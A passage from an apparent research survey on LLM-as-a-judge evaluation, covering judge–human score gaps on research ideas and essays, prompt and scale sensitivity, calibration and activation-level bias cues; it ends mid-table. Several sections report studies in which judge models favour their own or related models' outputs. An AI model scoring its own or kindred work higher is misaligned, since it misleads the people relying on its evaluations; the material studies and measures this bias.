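Scores for the machine-generated ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The machine-generated ideas went from scoring higher than the human ideas to scoring slightly lower, but with only 43 projects, none of the remaining differences were statistically significant.

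Different people reviewed the ideas and the finished projects, but a stricter second panel would probably have given the human ideas lower scores too, and their scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness hardly changed. Random errors in the first reviews also can't explain the drop in the AI ideas' scores, because they would largely average out over 24 ideas and the researchers didn't choose the ideas for their high scores.

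The written reviews suggest a better explanation. The first reviewers, who saw only the proposals, often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that the verdict was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". The second reviewers could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable metrics and high computing costs that the first reviewers had mostly overlooked. If the machine-generated ideas had more of these weaknesses than the human ideas, judging from the proposals alone would inflate their scores more.

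Feasibility was one such weakness, although the second panel didn't score it separately. Six of the 24 machine-generated ideas included plans for human evaluations, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save time and money. None of the human ideas needed this change. One proposal's plan to recruit native speakers had impressed reviewers, and the reviewers of the finished project criticised its lack of human evaluation. Leaving out the six ideas didn't change the overall result.

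The scores after execution aren't a perfect standard either. They are most convincing for effectiveness, which the experiments measured. A core method doesn't become less new when someone tries it, so part of the drop in novelty scores may come from reviewers being less impressed by a method that didn't work. The correlations between scores before and after execution were also mostly weak, so ideas that scored higher before execution didn't reliably score higher afterwards.

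Still, the results suggest that the first panel was itself biased toward the machine-generated ideas, which can hide the same bias in an LLM judge. Suppose a judge had given the human ideas 5.9 for novelty and the machine-generated ones 6.8. Those scores are about 1 point higher than the first panel's for both sources, so the judge looks equally lenient toward both. Compared with the scores given after execution, the judge's scores are still about 1 point higher for the human ideas but about 2.1 points higher for the machine-generated ones.

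### What "bias relative to humans" means

A judge bias of +0.9 relative to humans means that, for this kind of output and this rubric, the judge's scores average 0.9 points higher than those of a particular group of raters with particular information. It doesn't mean that the outputs deserve the lower score. Using a different group can change the number considerably. In *SoundnessBench*, the gap was larger against experts who had seen only the plans than against the original reviewers.

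The claim is still useful to someone who wants to predict the human score. For example, a team that uses an LLM judge to choose which proposals to send to a review panel needs to know how that panel would score them, even if the panel is too strict.

Comparing the gap across sources removes some of the dependence on the panel, but not all of it:

```
gap(machine) − gap(human-written) = [d(J, machine) − d(H, machine)] + noise
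```

Here d is zero for human-written outputs, as before. The panel's general severity cancels, so a panel that scores everything half a point too low does not distort the comparison. The panel's preference for one source, d(H, machine), remains. If it is positive, as the execution study suggests for that panel, the comparison understates the judge's bias towards machine-generated ideas.

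## Does the gap remain when another model does the judging?

To find out whether a judge–human gap belongs to one model, researchers can replace the judge and keep the outputs, the rubric and the human scores the same. For two judges, J1 and J2, and outputs from source k:

```
gap(J1) − gap(J2) = [b(J1) − b(J2)] + [d(J1, k) − d(J2, k)] + noise
```

Subtracting one judge's gap from the other's cancels the human panel's scores and any shift that the two judges share. If both judges score machine-written proposals 0.6 points too high, the 0.6 is in both gaps, so the subtraction removes it.

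If the gap disappears with the second judge, the first judge caused it. That judge may be lenient in general (b) or may favor outputs from this source (d). If the gap persists, LLM judges may be lenient in general, something in these outputs may raise every LLM judge's scores, or the human panel may be strict. Replacing the judge can't distinguish between these three explanations.

Changing the judge removed the gap in one study of research ideas but not in another. In *SoundnessBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 passed about 87% of the proposals under the standard prompt, while 58% were strong according to the reviewers' scores. GPT-5.4 passed 58% of the same proposals with the same prompt (we calculated both models' totals from the reported pass rates). Its gap was zero because it passed roughly 160 weak proposals and rejected roughly 160 strong ones. Its gap would probably still be positive against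 the stricter experts who saw only the plans. In RQ-Bench, both judges preferred GPT-5.5's questions to the references on novelty, while the experts preferred the references.

A new judge may also give different results because the software reads its replies differently, as Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) point out in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. In their own experiment with debating judges, the program recorded a vote for the first answer whenever it couldn't read a judge's opening verdict, and it didn't count how often this happened. A fair replacement test should report the share of unreadable replies for each judge.

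### Twelve graders, the same essays

Sunkavalli's essay audit applies this control to twelve judges. Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data. Each judge scored the same 977 Portuguese essays three times. Eleven also scored 1,400 English essays, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not because the provider had cut off access to it. The table shows the judge–human gaps, with the English ones averaged over four sets of essays.

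| Judge | Portuguese, points out of 1,000 | English, % of the score range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | −19.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | −11.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | −21.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | −16.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | −21.7 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | −16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | −17.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | −31.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | −17.8 |
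| Nova Lite | −148 | −21.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | −18.4 |

Almost every judge was harsher than the human graders, which contradicts the idea that LLM judges are lenient with everything. However, people wrote all the essays, and nobody scored them for novelty or feasibility.

The Portuguese gaps average −88 points, which is the shift the judges share, and individual judges vary around that average with a standard deviation of 64. If we treat the twelve judges as a random sample of LLM judges, the average for all such judges is probably between about −130 and −50. Several of the twelve are versions of the same model, so the true uncertainty is larger. The −88 could come from severe judges or lenient human graders. The Portuguese human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, and the dataset contains no information about the graders. The English essays had two trained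 raters each, whose averages differed by only about 1% of the range, so the negative gaps there are harder to attribute to one lenient rater.

Two judges picked at random from the twelve would typically differ by about 90 points on the Portuguese essays, so replacing one judge with another could easily make a moderate gap disappear, double or change sign.

Versions of the same model can differ in their scoring as much as models from different companies do. Scores on the Portuguese essays rose by 45 points from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by 133 from 4.5 to 4.6. They rose by 125 from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite, and fell by 71 from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 and by 19 from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6. All five shifts were larger than chance would produce. If a team scored one generator's ideas with Sonnet 4.5 and another's with Sonnet 4.6, the second generator could look worse only because the judge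 had changed.

A shift between versions may not apply to other material either. Sonnet 4.6 was much harsher than Sonnet 4.5 on the Portuguese essays but slightly more lenient on the English ones. Agreement with the human scores also changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had expected only severity to change, which would make the shift hard to notice. A more direct check is to have both versions score the same few texts. With 20 essays, it would usually detect every shift except the 19-point one, which needs about 100.

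### When the judge also wrote the outputs

Self-preference can look the same as general leniency when a study contains only the judge's own ideas. Suppose a judge scores every idea 0.3 points above the human panel and adds another 0.6 to its own. The gap in this study would be 0.9. A second judge with the same general leniency and no reason to favour these ideas would have a gap of 0.3. Comparing the two judges shows that 0.6 points of the gap come from the first judge, but doesn't show whether it adds them to every idea or only to its own.

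Family preference, a judge's tendency to favour related models, causes the same problem but is harder to notice because the judge and the generator have different names. Replacing one GPT model with another may leave most of this bias in place.

A judge can also prefer its own work because it lacks skill. A model that gets a problem wrong may be unable to see why its answer is wrong, and so prefer it to a correct one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own inferior answer with how often it prefers a similarly inferior answer from another model, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

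### The regression in *Play Favorites*

Spiliopoulou and colleagues separate a judge's general level from its extra credit to itself with a regression, which in full has this form:

```
judge's score = α + δ + β × (human score)
                + γ × (1 if the judge wrote the text, otherwise 0)
                + λ × (1 if a related model wrote it, otherwise 0)
                + η + error
```

- α is a baseline for all judges, and δ is how far this judge's level lies above or below it.
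- β is how much the judge's score rises when the human score rises by one point. If β is 1, the judge's general shift is the same for weak and strong texts.
- γ is self-preference, the extra credit for the judge's own texts at the same human score.
- λ is family preference. It applies to texts by the judge's relatives but not to its own, so the two bonuses don't overlap.
- η is a shift for the quality being scored, since LLM judges may, for example, be more generous about conciseness than about helpfulness.

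We can estimate the judge's general shift and β from texts by unrelated models, then estimate γ from the judge's own texts. If β is 1 and a judge scores unrelated models' texts 0.3 points higher than humans do and its own texts 0.5 points higher, the general shift is 0.3 and γ is 0.2. This works only with texts from several models.

The method also assumes that human scores capture the quality of the texts, and that people and judges have the same preferences apart from self-preference. If length raises a judge's scores more than it raises human scores, and the judge also writes long texts, the regression may count the effect of length as self-preference. When Spiliopoulou and colleagues added a term for length, their estimates hardly changed. The results were also similar when they allowed the relation between human and judge scores to be curved.

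Noise in the human scores is harder to remove. It lowers the estimate of β, so the regression doesn't fully adjust for differences in quality. If the true β is 0.8, noise lowers the estimate to 0.4, and the judge's own texts are on average 0.05 points better than the others, then the regression will show (0.8 − 0.4) × 0.05 = 0.02 points of self-preference even if the judge has none.

They found an effect of about that size. Their data contain 5,364 texts that nine models wrote in response to 596 prompts for answers and summaries. Three trained people scored each text on six qualities, such as helpfulness and logical correctness, and the same nine models also judged the texts. The model judges' average scores were mostly between 0.90 and the maximum of 1. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own texts. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference, and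 Llama 3 8B scored its own texts too low, mainly on faithfulness to the source. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured texts from other models in their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges didn't.

The human raters agreed only moderately (an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28), so noise could explain part of these estimates. But the results were similar when the researchers replaced the human scores with average scores from LLM judges in an unrelated model family. Noise alone also wouldn't easily explain why some judges favour their own outputs and others don't.

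A bonus of 0.02 can reverse the order of two strong models whose scores are almost equal, but it is much smaller than the gaps for novelty. On a scale from 1 to 5 it would be about 0.08 points, whereas the story judge scored novelty more than a full point above the volunteers, and the judge's model had written none of the stories. The 0.02 estimate may understate self-preference, because scores so close to the maximum leave little room for a bonus. The judgments also date from November 2024, so the models are old, and none of the six qualities was novelty or feasibility.

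### The same answers, different judges

A simpler way to detect family preference is to test whether a model's answers do better with a judge from the same family than with judges from other families. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Who Judges Matters* on four families of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, for 194 prompts. No judge evaluated its own answers. A win counted as 1 and a tie as 0.5, and the table shows the averages as percentages.

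| Answers from | Related judge | Average of the other three judges | Difference before rounding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 |

All four families did better with their own judge. Comparing judges on the same answers shows that Yi and Qwen each scored 7.6 points higher with their own. Looked at alone, the Yi judge seems neutral, since it gave Yi's answers 49.7% and the other families' answers 50.1% on average, while the Qwen judge seems heavily biased, since it gave Qwen's answers 62.0% and the others 46.0%. But the unrelated judges also rated Qwen's answers highest and Yi's lowest, so these figures partly reflect the answers' general appeal.

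A related judge might still value real merits that the other judges miss. To check this, Awuni and colleagues added two human annotators' verdicts to a regression for 248 of the comparisons, and the family effect hardly changed. The annotators agreed on only two thirds of the cases they saw, so this check could have missed small differences in quality.

The bias seems to be partly a preference for familiar text. Awuni and colleagues measured how well each judge could predict the answers, word by word. Judges gave text from their own model family about twice the probability they gave other text, and adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because something else could make text both easier to predict and more appealing to the judge. But it suggests how a bias could remain when the judge changes. If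 LLMs in general predict one another's writing better than human writing, unrelated judges could all favour machine-written ideas, and a related judge could favour them a little more.

The table probably understates the differences, because the researchers counted a comparison as a tie if the judge's choice changed when the two answers swapped places, which happened in 55.4% of cases. Among the remaining comparisons, the average difference was 21 points instead of 6.7, though this is a selected group in which the Qwen judge is over-represented.

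### Do more capable judges favour themselves less?

Using the strongest model available as the judge may not avoid self-preference. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models and did not find that poorer judges were more prone to it. Each model answered 100 everyday prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored the answers from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their scores differed by at most 0.25.

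Each model then compared its own answers with equally good answers from other models, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own in both orders. As a baseline, they took pairs of answers by other models, marked one answer in each pair as the target, and counted how often the judge chose it in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answers 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, so its self-preference was +30.7 points. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 19.3% and 42.2%, or −22.9 points. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models, and three were close to neutral.

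To measure judging ability, the researchers gave the models pairs of answers with clearly unequal scores. Thirteen models chose the better answer at least 80% of the time. Six of these favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four favoured others by more than 8 points, and three were in between. LongCat-Flash-Chat had both the highest accuracy, 87%, and the strongest self-preference. The quality of a model's own answers also had no clear relation to its self-preference.

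However, the baseline measures the judge's consistency and doesn't account for how appealing the judge's own answers are. Neither answer in a pair by other models has a special status, so a judge will choose the target in about half of the cases where it makes a consistent choice. If GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro underrated LongCat's answers, a fair judge would also prefer LongCat's answers to the supposedly equal ones, and LongCat would appear to favour itself. Comparing LongCat's choices with the other judges' choices on the same pairs, as Awuni and colleagues did for families, would remove this problem.

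Three human experts grouped answers of equal quality, and their groups matched the automatic classification in 79.8% of pairs. Because the researchers had chosen difficult cases, this is reasonable support for the method, but it doesn't rule out errors that favour or harm particular models. The study gives good reason not to assume that a strong judge is neutral, but it is weaker evidence about which models favour themselves.

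More capable judges do seem less prone to some other biases. In the tests by Yang, Hou and Yang, reversing the order of two answers changed which one the smallest judge, Qwen3 1.7B, chose in 32% of cases, compared with 12–15% for the much more accurate MiniMax judges.

### Averaging the judges

A common response to biased judges is to average several of them. Suppose each judge's shift consists of a part that all LLM judges share and a part of its own. For m judges:

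```
average gap = shared shift + (sum of individual shifts) / m + noise
```

Averaging the scores of more judges tends to cancel their individual shifts, but not the shift they share. In the essay audit, averaging all twelve judges would remove the 219-point spread between them and leave scores 88 points below the human scores.

Judges can agree closely with one another and still all score ideas higher than the human panel does. For example, three judges that score every idea 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 points above the panel, respectively, agree almost perfectly with one another.

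Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, looked for an error of this kind in ratings of behaviour. The 25 models filled in a questionnaire about their own habits and wrote 2,500 replies to ordinary prompts. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rated every reply except those by models from the judge's own provider, and 151 people rated 300 of the replies.

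On responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to the user and engages with the request, the LLM judges' ratings correlated at 0.53 with the models' self-descriptions. Human ratings correlated with those self-descriptions at only 0.18, although the human and LLM ratings agreed fairly well with each other (0.59). One explanation is that a common notion of a helpful assistant affects both how LLMs describe themselves and how they judge other models. Differences in length, formatting and exclamation marks did not explain the result.

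The evidence for a shared bias here is suggestive, as Contreras also concludes. The pattern appeared on one of five traits, with a p-value of 0.04 that wasn't corrected for testing five traits. Noise in the human ratings explains a little of the difference, but correcting for it raises the 0.18 only to 0.26. The study compared how people and judges ranked the models, so it can't show whether the judges' scores were too high.

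A second difference in the study is less convincing. The judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. Contreras takes this as a sign that judges rely more on length, but most of the difference may come from having too few human ratings. Those ratings were very noisy, with an estimated reliability of 0.31, and correcting for that noise raises their correlation with word count to about 0.79.

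There is stronger evidence that LLM judges share errors on tasks with an accepted answer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority label from 100 people served as the correct answer for each of 1,000 items. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

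```
effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × correlation]
                = 9 / [1 + 8 × 0.39] ≈ 2.2
```

Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent votes. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

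Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. When Yang, Hou and Yang took a majority vote over five answers from Qwen3 1.7B instead of using one, accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the model mostly repeated its mistakes.

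## Does the gap remain when the judge's instructions or scale change?

A score comes from a model and a prompt together, so a gap that survives a change of model may still depend on the wording. To test this, researchers keep the model and the outputs and change the rubric, the strictness of the instructions, the scale, the examples or the order of reasoning and scoring. For two prompts, p1 and p2, and outputs from source k:

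```
gap(p1) − gap(p2) = [b(J, p1) − b(J, p2)] + [d(J, k, p1) − d(J, k, p2)] + noise
```

A team can measure the effect of a prompt without a human panel, because the human scores cancel when one prompt's gap is subtracted from the other's, as they do when comparing two judges. The team needs a panel only to find out which prompt brings the judge's scores closer to people's. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily make the judge better, as this made-up example shows.

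| Rater | Scores for four ideas | Mean gap | Correlation with panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human panel | 2, 3, 3, 4 | – | – |
| Judge, plain prompt | 3, 4, 4, 5 | +1 | 1 |
| Judge, strict prompt A | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Judge, strict prompt B | 3, 3, 4, 2 | 0 | −0.5 |

Both strict prompts remove the gap, but prompt B also ruins the ranking.

The wording of the instructions can change a judge's average score substantially. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), LLM judges scored answers to test questions from 1 to 10, and strict instructions lowered the average from about 8.5 to about 5.5. That three-point drop is larger than the 2.07-point gap for originality in Ruan and colleagues' data, so a strict prompt could easily reverse a gap of that size, with the judge scoring lower than the human raters.

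The strict prompt in *SoundnessBench* moved the judge's threshold but did not make it better at telling good from bad. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) found that a strict prompt could make pairwise judges worse. On 102 pairs in which a benchmark labels one answer as better, the strict prompt lowered the share of correct choices from 82.4% to 58.8% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 87.3% to 79.4% for Qwen3.6-35B.

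### Which idea is novel?

Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested prompts for judging novelty, using three GPT-5 models and three Claude models as judges. They searched the reviews of ICLR 2026 submissions for statements about originality. A paper counted as novel if most reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and its ratings were in the top tenth of its area. Low-novelty papers met the opposite conditions. The judges were tested on 154 novel and 145 low-novelty ideas, each a paper's abstract with the results removed.

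The human-only comparison paired a novel idea with a low-novelty one from the same area. The human-plus-generated comparison paired a novel human idea with one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated from only the name of the research area. Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that every generated idea was less novel than its human counterpart. As a check, a computer science professor read 30 pairs without knowing the sources, including 25 that the strongest judge had got wrong, and chose the human idea every time.

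Each judge compared each pair six times, three times in each order, and the majority decided. The reference prompt defined novelty at length and warned against rewarding haphazard combinations of known methods. Another prompt said that reviewers at a top conference had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. A third left out the reviewers and simply asked which idea was novel. The published accuracies imply these choices by GPT-5.4 on the 154 human-plus-generated pairs:

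| Prompt | Chose the human idea | Tie | Chose the generated idea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 120 | 8 | 26 |
| Which did reviewers find novel? | 144 | 4 | 6 |
| Which is novel? | 63 | 15 | 76 |

When the judge's instructions no longer mentioned reviewers, accuracy fell from 93.5% to 40.9%, with ties counted as failures. The verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. Two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right, whether or not the assumption about generated ideas holds.

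On the human-only pairs, the same change of wording lowered GPT-5.4's result by only about 7 points, compared with 21 for Claude Opus 4.6. Testing the two judges only on human papers would therefore have made GPT-5.4 look steadier, although it was the less steady of the two on generated ideas.

Differences in prose style don't seem to explain the reversal. After Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote every idea as a short plan with a purpose and a mechanism, GPT-5.4's accuracy was 90.3% with the question about reviewers and 22.1% with the bare question. Mentioning reviewers may prompt the judge to guess which idea comes from a real submission, and a generated idea's content may reveal that it was generated, even in a plan. If so, the high accuracy partly reflects recognising the source instead of assessing novelty.

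The judge's prompt also affects comparisons between two models' ideas. Sternlicht and colleagues paired ideas from a stronger and a weaker model of the same family. Changing the prompt altered between 13.0% and 56.5% of a judge's verdicts. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Claude Opus 4.5's win rate against Sonnet 4.5 ranged from 38.3% to 66.9% across prompts.

Retrieval and extra reasoning improved accuracy much less than choosing a good question did. Giving the judges five abstracts of related papers raised accuracy by at most 16 points, and only for some of them. Lowering the reasoning effort from high to low reduced accuracy by at most 7 points and sometimes increased it. In ten cases where retrieval had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, GPT-5.4 tended either to dismiss a new combination because separate papers contained its parts or to accept an old idea because none of the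 five abstracts covered it.

### From choices to scores

A judge's choices between pairs of ideas don't show how far a change in prompt would move its scores. Leniency that raises both scores equally doesn't affect the choice, so two prompts could produce identical choices even if their average scores were three points apart. If a judge's internal scores for two ideas are 4.0 and 3.9, raising only the lower score by 0.2 is enough to reverse the choice.

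Excluding ties, GPT-5.4 chose the human idea in 96% of pairs with the question about reviewers and in 45% with the bare question. If the difference between the two ideas' internal scores follows a bell curve across pairs, then by a rough calculation its average was about 1.9 standard deviations lower with the bare question. The size of that shift in points depends on how widely the differences are spread. It is about 0.6 points if the standard deviation is 0.3 points, and 1.9 points if the standard deviation is 1 point.

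The reversal is relevant to source-dependent bias because every pair contained one human idea and one machine-generated idea. The judge's relative preference for machine-generated ideas, d, changed with the prompt, so a team that measures d with one prompt can't assume the same value for another.

Sternlicht and colleagues also asked the judges whether single ideas were novel enough for a top conference, which is closer to absolute scoring. Of the 299 human-written ideas, 52% counted as novel. The published figures imply that, with the demanding reference prompt, GPT-5.1 called 53% of the ideas novel and GPT-5.4 only 26%, so GPT-5.4's gap was negative. GPT-5.1 called 77% of the novel ideas and 27% of the others novel, while the rates for GPT-5.4 were 45% and 7%. Both judges were about equally good at telling novel ideas from the others (d′ from signal detection theory was about 1.35 for each),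 so they differed almost entirely in their thresholds for calling an idea novel.

Deleting the warnings about trivial novelty, which probably makes a judge more lenient, helped some judges and hurt others. It raised macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights novel and non-novel ideas equally, by 10.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 7.1 for GPT-5.2, which had also accepted only about a quarter of the ideas. It lowered macro-F1 by 6.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 6.7 for Claude Opus 4.6, which had already accepted about half.

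Deleting the whole definition of novelty had a different effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 10.3 points, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each lost more than 5. It's hard to predict from a prompt's wording alone whether it will produce a gain or a loss for a given judge.

### Scales, labels and examples

Changing the scale changes the raw gap even if the judge behaves the same, since 0.5 points on a scale from 0 to 5 corresponds to 1 point on a scale from 0 to 10. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the judge's behaviour changes too. Twelve graduate students and six LLMs scored the same 150 items on three scales. The items came from six benchmarks and included chat answers, summaries and moral choices, but no research ideas. The table compares the average human and LLM scores.

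| Scale | Absolute agreement (ICC) | Mean absolute difference, % of scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5 |

Agreement was slightly better on the 0–5 scale than on the others. The differences are absolute values, so they can't show whether any scale makes LLM judges score higher. The students also changed scales, so some of the effect may come from changes in their scoring. For chat answers, agreement was best on the 0–10 scale, but that result is based on only 25 items.

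Li and colleagues also converted each LLM's scores to a common range and checked whether they matched across scales. Absolute agreement averaged 0.96 for moral choices and 0.74 for chat answers. Random variation may explain part of the disagreement, because the researchers used a setting at which an LLM's replies vary from run to run. Still, for open-ended work, converting a judge's scores from one scale to another does not reliably reproduce the scores it gives on the second scale.

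Edits to the judge's prompt that add no information still change many individual scores. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had five LLMs score chat-style answers from 1 to 5. The researchers listed the rubric from 5 down to 1 or in random order, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. Between 16% and 52% of the scores changed, depending on the judge, the dataset and the edit. For GPT-4o, the range was 16% to 28%.

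The average size of these changes was at most 0.34 points for GPT-4o and 0.69 for any judge. The mean score can't have moved more than that, because increases and decreases partly cancel. If novelty scores are no more sensitive than these, rubric order and labels could not account for the gaps of more than a point that Tutone and colleagues found with their judge on short stories.

Adding a reference answer worth 5 points had a larger effect. It changed 35–49% of the scores, and the average change across all answers, including those whose scores stayed the same, was 0.41 to 0.77 points. Some of these changes may be corrections, because a reference answer gives the judge new information.

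Examples can change the scores of unrelated work. The researchers noticed this in a financial assistant, where one example of a 4-point answer changed the scores of unrelated answers. In Edwards and colleagues' study of milk frother sketches, GPT-4o's creativity gap was smaller with rated examples than without, but the version with examples also left out the sketch.

### Evidence before scores

A larger change is to hide the original text from the model that scores it, as CreaEval does (*Decoupled Analysis-Judging*, Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). One LLM reads a response step by step, recording evidence for each quality in the rubric and a short summary to carry into the next step. Another LLM assigns the scores using only this evidence and the rubric.

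Wang and colleagues tested CreaEval on 200 responses to a creative problem-solving task, which two people had also scored. The task starts with a future scenario and has six steps, from finding challenges to writing an action plan. When LLMs scored the responses directly, their originality scores for the proposed solutions clustered near the top of the scale. With CreaEval, the originality scores were more spread out, and their agreement with the human scores (weighted kappa) rose from 0.32 to 0.70.

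Kappa would rise if the judge became less lenient or ranked better. CreaEval must have done more than lower the scores, because the Pearson correlation, which ignores a constant shift, rose from 0.33 to 0.69 on average over all qualities.

Asking for reasons before the score did not raise kappa. Average kappa was 0.22 with step-by-step reasoning, 0.24 with direct scoring and 0.64 with CreaEval. When a single LLM wrote the analysis in a table and then scored the response, kappa was 0.21. This suggests that separating analysis from scoring matters more than which comes first.

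However, much of the judging has already happened by the time the evidence reaches the scoring model, because the evidence contains phrases such as "low importance" and "a minor issue". A lenient first model could in principle pass its leniency on. Average kappa stayed above 0.6 with every combination of models that Wang and colleagues tried, so the result is less likely to depend on one particular model.

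### Scores without anything to judge

The most direct way to test whether a judge tends toward certain scores is to ask it for a rating without giving it any work to rate. If it still produces 4s and 5s, the quality of the work can't be the reason.

Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, ask the model for a random whole number within the range of the scale. They average the probabilities that it assigns to each number over ten wordings of the request. An unbiased model would give each of n scores a probability of 1/n, so any departure from that counts as a preference. The correction divides out this preference when the model later judges real text:

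```
corrected P(y) ∝ judged P(y) × [ (1/n) / random P(y) ]^λ
```

Here y is a score and λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 5, a model picks 5 as its random number 40% of the time, 3 and 4 each 20% of the time, and 1 and 2 each 10% of the time. For a real proposal, it gives a probability of 0.2 to 3 and 0.4 to both 4 and 5, so the average score is 4.2. With λ = 1, the correction halves the weight of 5 relative to 3 and 4. After rescaling, the probabilities of 3, 4 and 5 are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and the average falls to 4.0.

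The five small open-weight models they tested did not all favour the same numbers. Llama 3.1 8B and Prometheus, a model trained specifically to judge, tended towards the highest number. Gemma 2 9B tended towards both ends of the scale, and Qwen2.5 14B and Mistral 7B towards 1 on most ranges. These tendencies also changed with the range and when the researchers put the instructions for a real scoring task before the request. So this method doesn't show a general bias towards high scores, or even a fixed bias in each model.

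On summaries, the task-specific correction reduced the mean squared error against human scores from 2.15 to 1.02 on average, but raised the rank correlation only from 0.34 to 0.38, so it mostly fixed the level and spread of the scores. The researchers chose λ using human-scored texts, so the correction still needs some human ratings.

The correction hardly worked for ratings of how helpful chat answers were. Most of the models gave nearly everything a 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, but they seldom produced 3 as a random number, so the correction pushed their scores further towards 3. Asking for random numbers can't reveal a preference that appears only when the model reads real text.

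An older method, contextual calibration, stays closer to the judging task. It gives the model the scoring prompt with a meaningless input such as "N/A" and corrects for the scores it produces. In tests by Asato and colleagues, it reduced the error on summaries to 1.40 and beat the random-number method at rating how related two sentences are. But while a random number has no right answer, an empty proposal arguably deserves the lowest novelty score, so a judge that gives it a 1 may still be lenient with real proposals.

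Usami and colleagues measure a judge's "dark current" by giving it two identical answers and counting how often it picks a winner instead of declaring a tie. This test can't detect leniency, because a judge that would give both copies 5 out of 5 when they deserve 3 still passes. All three models in their first study declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary texts, but Llama 3.1 8B picked a winner in all 80 trials where both answers were empty or contained only spaces. Pooling all its trials would give a failure rate of 67%, although it made no errors on ordinary text. A judge's reaction to blank inputs may therefore be a poor predictor of its reaction to real ones.

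### Inside the judge

Xu and colleagues looked for the source of biased scores in the judge's activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes a text. They took answers to 4,500 questions and added cues that leave the content unchanged, such as a claim that the answer came from GPT-4 or that 87% of reviewers found it unhelpful. In three open-weight models, each type of cue shifted the activations in a characteristic direction.

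The researchers tested whether these directions affect the score by adding them to the activations for unaltered answers, which reproduced the biased scores. Subtracting them from the activations for answers with a cue brought the scores back to near normal. Random changes of the same size had at most a tenth of the effect. The direction for a different cue had less than half the effect of the matching one, but clearly more than a random change, so the directions partly overlap.

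These directions describe how judges reacted to particular cues, and most of the reactions were penalties. Under the strict prompt, negative cues lowered average scores by 0.36 to 0.94 points across seven judges. Positive cues raised them by at most 0.24, even with two cues excluded from that average that were meant to raise scores but lowered them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the only positive cue with a clear effect was a statement that the answer had been carefully revised, which added about 0.8 points. Naming GPT-4 as the source added almost nothing.

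The strict instructions lowered the average score for unaltered answers by three points but didn't change this pattern of reactions. General leniency and sensitivity to cues can therefore vary separately, and the activation study explains only the sensitivity. Its cues didn't include the features that might make a research idea look novel, such as very specific detail or confident technical vocabulary.

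## Does the gap remain when the outputs come from another method or from people?

Besides replacing the judge or rewording its prompt, researchers can keep the judges, rubric and human panel the same and change where the outputs come from. The judges and the panel score the new method's ideas together with ideas from older methods and from people, and the researchers compute the judge–human gap separately for each source.

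Suppose a judge scores a new generator's ideas 0.9 points higher than the human panel does. Measuring the same gap for ideas from another method and from people shows whether the judge scores ideas higher in general or mainly those from this generator.

| Gap, new generator | Gap, older generators | Gap, people's ideas | Likely reading |
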